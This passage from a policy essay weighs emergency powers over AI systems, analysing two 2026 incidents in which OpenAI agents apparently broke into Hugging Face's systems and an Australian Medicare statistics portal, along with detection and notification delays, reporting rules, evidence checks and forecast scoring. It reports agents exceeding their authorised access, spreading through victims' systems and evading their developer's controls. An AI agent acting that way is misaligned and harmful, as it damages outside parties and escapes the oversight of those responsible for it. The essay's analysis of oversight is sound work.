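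C is easy to underestimate. It includes the damage a power does after the danger has passed, since many powers outlive their crises, and the risk that people ignore a later, true alarm, which the Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* raises. Checking a claim can also improve the response to it. Deeks and Eichensehr, in *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*, argue that friction in government, meaning debate and disagreement over policy, can produce better policies, protect individual rights and slow the resort to war. On their view, officials who skip the argument lose a chance to improve the remedy even when the claim turns out to be true, and the formula leaves out that loss.

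An official can also get around the formula by naming a big enough harm. If L is 100,000 instead of 100, the threshold in the first example falls to about 0.0002, and almost any delay looks intolerable. This arithmetic troubled Luban in the ticking-bomb argument. Large values of L can't simply be forbidden, because some dangers are enormous, and a government facing a new and deadly virus should act on thin evidence. It is better to make officials defend q separately. However terrible the harm, they should be able to say what they could prevent by acting today but not by acting on Thursday.

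### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

Two AI incidents show which part of a response takes longest. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a web portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of messages released to the Australian parliament.

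| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First warning signs inside OpenAI | Late May | None reported |
| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 18 June, US time |
| OpenAI connects it to its own models | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 or 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learns | 16 July of the attack, 21 July of its source | Late September |
| Outside findings | 26 August | Government accepts its review's findings on 10 November |

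Hugging Face had very little time to respond, because the agents spread to several of its systems within about a day of getting in. But according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own and ended it two days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July confirms that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity when the two companies made contact.

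Slow detection at OpenAI delayed the response. One of its teams had seen some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, but the leaders handling it did not understand the significance of the agents' activity, and testing resumed. After Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems, the agents stayed active inside OpenAI's network for six more days, until an alert on 19 July. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop its own tests, so a legal power to shut them down would have helped only if someone outside the company had known to use it.

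A duty to report near misses could have given a regulator up to six weeks' notice, though a regulator reading about odd behaviour in May might have seen no more significance in it than OpenAI's own leaders did. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under California's SB 53 require physical harm to have happened already. The institute wants near misses to count too.

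In the Medicare case, 88 days passed between the intrusion, on 19 June Australian time, and the evening the portal went offline. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell the Australian government. The government took the remaining five. Detection therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the delay and notification for a third. The split is approximate because OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August but may have known sooner, in which case notification accounts for more of the delay.

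OpenAI can say in its defence that it found the incident by reviewing billions of agent runs and came forward unasked. Its review found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, and Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The 29 days are harder to defend. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, started validating the flaw on a Monday and confirmed it by Tuesday, though it had OpenAI's description and knew its own system.

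The government lost time too. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. The government did not need an emergency power, because it could switch off its own portal at any time, but it had no right to be told. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying anyone was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

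Australia's response fits the four questions fairly well. Ministers ordered a rapid review, which took about seven weeks, and accepted its findings. They plan to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make reporting compulsory and create a regulator, and nobody claimed that Parliament had to pass it in a week. National standards due by the end of 2026 will supply some of the detail sooner, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished press report.

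### If attacks get faster

The same report quotes Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, as saying that the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. This is one minister's figure, reported second-hand, so it is better treated as a warning than as a measurement. If it is right, and harm builds up evenly, the numbers in the first example leave about two hours and twenty minutes for checking. OpenAI's email went unread for more than three times the ten-hour window.

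Reporting rules would not help the first victim of such an attack. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rules. The European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Even California's 24-hour rule for urgent cases allows more than ten hours. If the clock starts when the company learns what its system has done, as it did for OpenAI on 20 July, the attack may already be over. A report can still protect the next victim, or the same one if the attacker returns.

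Very fast attacks are therefore a reason to give authority in advance to whoever runs the system under attack. An operator who disconnects her own server doesn't need a court order and usually does little harm if she is wrong. The same is true of a developer that stops its own test, and developers can automate the stop. If neither will act and the government has to step in, the speed of the attack still doesn't justify a long order, because if an attack can do its damage in ten hours, officials will probably know within days whether they were right to intervene.

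Asking for evidence beforehand is one of the usual safeguards, but it is useless when the decision has to be made before any check could be finished. The review then has to come afterwards, and it is useful only if the people who acted kept a record of what they knew at the time.

### Who could check a claim within hours

Nobody could have reconstructed the Hugging Face attack in hours. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how the public account changed. Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, reported limited access and said the company was still assessing the effects on customers. A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. Later edits corrected the length of the campaign, and on 30 July the company corrected its account of third parties' role. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August, 37 days after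 OpenAI had made the connection.

To issue an emergency order, officials need to know only whether a system is doing harm now, who owns it, whether the owner can and will stop it, and what will be lost by tomorrow. Several people could quickly answer some of these questions, but each has a weakness.

| Who could check | What they can see at once | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's security staff | Their own logs and running tests | They would be judging their employer |
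| The victim | The intrusion into its own systems | It may not know whose agent it is |
| A national cyber agency | Reports from victims and companies, and secret intelligence | It learns only what others tell it or what it intercepts |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever the developer shows them | The developer can limit their access and their questions |
| A judge on call | What the government files | She hears one side and has no technical staff |

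A workable check would probably combine them: an evaluator or a cyber agency would compare the developer's records with the victim's, and a judge would decide whether the result supports the order. They would need time-stamped logs that the agents could not alter, a list of which models were running and where, the victim's logs for the same hours, and any earlier internal warnings. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California let its emergency office compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish findings, and that developers preserve evidence for five years. It also wants reporting duties to depend on observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, so that companies do not have to judge whether an event has materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

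Secrecy could defeat such a check even when nobody means harm. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree to make nothing about the breach public "without mutual agreement". It is good practice to keep a flaw quiet until it is fixed, but the portal had been offline for three days by then, so publication could no longer have helped anyone attack it. The government's continuing investigation was a fair reason for a short silence, but such an agreement also lets the company delay outside questions.

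Dependence on the developer is the larger problem. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to do the work and to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The narrow brief probably helped them finish 91 pages by late August, but it left out the warning signs of late May and the six days in which the agents went on working inside OpenAI's network. Those periods matter most for judging whether the company could have acted sooner, and the public's only account of them comes from OpenAI.

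The Australian minister's briefing of 18 September said there was no evidence of access to patient-level records, which is close to what OpenAI had written eight days earlier. The agency was still going through its logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI's message described. The agency was right to check, and a regulator with a day to decide might not have been able to.

Reporting to governments has the same gap. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but did not report another incident, from May, involving its agents. The institute thinks unclear legal definitions may partly explain this. Australia's review recommended some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. That should bring in more reports but would leave some misconduct unpunished.

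### Limits to set before an emergency

Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, worries that fear of catastrophic AI will make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency has happened. He wants legislators to limit the trigger, scope and duration of these powers in advance, starting with an objective trigger that others can verify. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, would make the government defend a shutdown before a judge and prove that a model has crossed a clear risk threshold. He concedes that such safeguards slow the response. Both write for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, but their proposals would also help people who want a shutdown power that can survive a court challenge.

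A trigger that outsiders can verify usually describes something that has already happened, so it comes too late to prevent the first harm. Zhang and colleagues favour a middle course between such triggers and forecasts, in which developers commit beforehand to safety measures that take effect when a model shows a specified dangerous ability in testing. Outsiders could then check whether a model had reached a threshold that everyone knew in advance. But a company that both chooses the threshold and runs the tests can set it where it is unlikely to matter.

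Duration is easier to control, and the formula shows how much it matters. Suppose a mistaken shutdown does one unit of damage a day, with the harm still 100 and the claim 30 per cent likely to be true. A 45-day order, the length of the provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act, has a C of 45, and no value of q can justify issuing it before a check. A three-day order has a C of 3, and the threshold for q falls to 0.07. Officials who accept a short order can therefore act on weaker evidence. In practice, the damage from a mistake does not shrink in proportion to the length of the order, since some customers will leave for good after one day without service.

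This is the case for provisional orders with rapid court review. Such an order takes effect at once and lapses after a few days unless a judge who has heard the company confirms it. Because the check comes after the action, this answers most of Londono's concern about delay. American surveillance law already works this way. In an emergency, the attorney general can immediately approve surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, but must tell a judge of the special court and apply for an order within a fixed time.

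The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 let the government begin emergency surveillance if it applied to a judge within 24 hours. Congress extended the deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008, so a judge may now see the evidence much later. Legislators could lengthen a short limit on emergency AI orders in the same way. Officials could also issue one short order after another, as the Energy Department did with the Campbell coal plant. Legislators can forbid a second order on the same facts and require the government, rather than the company, to bring the case to court. Judges may still defer, as they did to General DeWitt in 1943, but it is easier to question an official's prediction once the predicted date has passed.

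Any limit can also fail if officials can use a broader power instead. In a chapter abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026), two law professors write that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks that the executive can invoke at will". A carefully limited AI law would do little if a president could shut down the same model under the general emergency statutes. A 2022 Cato Institute proposal would limit those statutes too, by ending any national emergency after about 20 days unless Congress approved it.

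### Scoring the stated window afterwards

Officials who claim that time is short are making a forecast, and others can later check how accurate it was. When officials ask for a power, they could be required to state in writing how likely the harm is without it and by what date. A court or an inspector would hold the statement and publish it after a fixed delay.

Weather forecasters use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Suppose an office claims an 80 per cent chance of serious danger on ten occasions and the danger is real on three. Its score is (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.46. An office that had said 30 per cent each time would have scored 0.21.

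A claim that there is no time is hard to test afterwards because emergency powers are supposed to change the outcome. If officials shut down a model and no attack follows, either the order worked or no attack was coming. Investigators can still check parts of the claim. They may be able to tell from logs whether the system was still active, and they can work out how long a proper check would have taken. They can also see when officials used the power. An agency that warns of a coming attack and then waits for weeks, as the CIA did with Abu Zubaydah, has contradicted its own claim of urgency, whether or not the threat was real.

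The government should delay publishing its statement that there is no time if publication would put a source at risk, but it should give the statement to a court the day it is made. War Department officials would have found it much harder to suppress General DeWitt's original report if a court had held a dated copy.

Scoring could also make officials too cautious. In the summer of 2001 some analysts gave true warnings without a date or a target, and a system that punished every false alarm would discourage warnings like these. If an office gives threats a 30 per cent chance, about seven in ten should not happen, and nobody should count those seven as failures. There may also be too few AI shutdowns for an average to mean much, and one dramatic case could dominate the record. Until there are more, the published statements will be more useful than the score, because readers can compare what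 officials claimed to know with what the logs later showed. The register should include the requests that courts or ministers refused, since only those cases show what happens when nobody acts.
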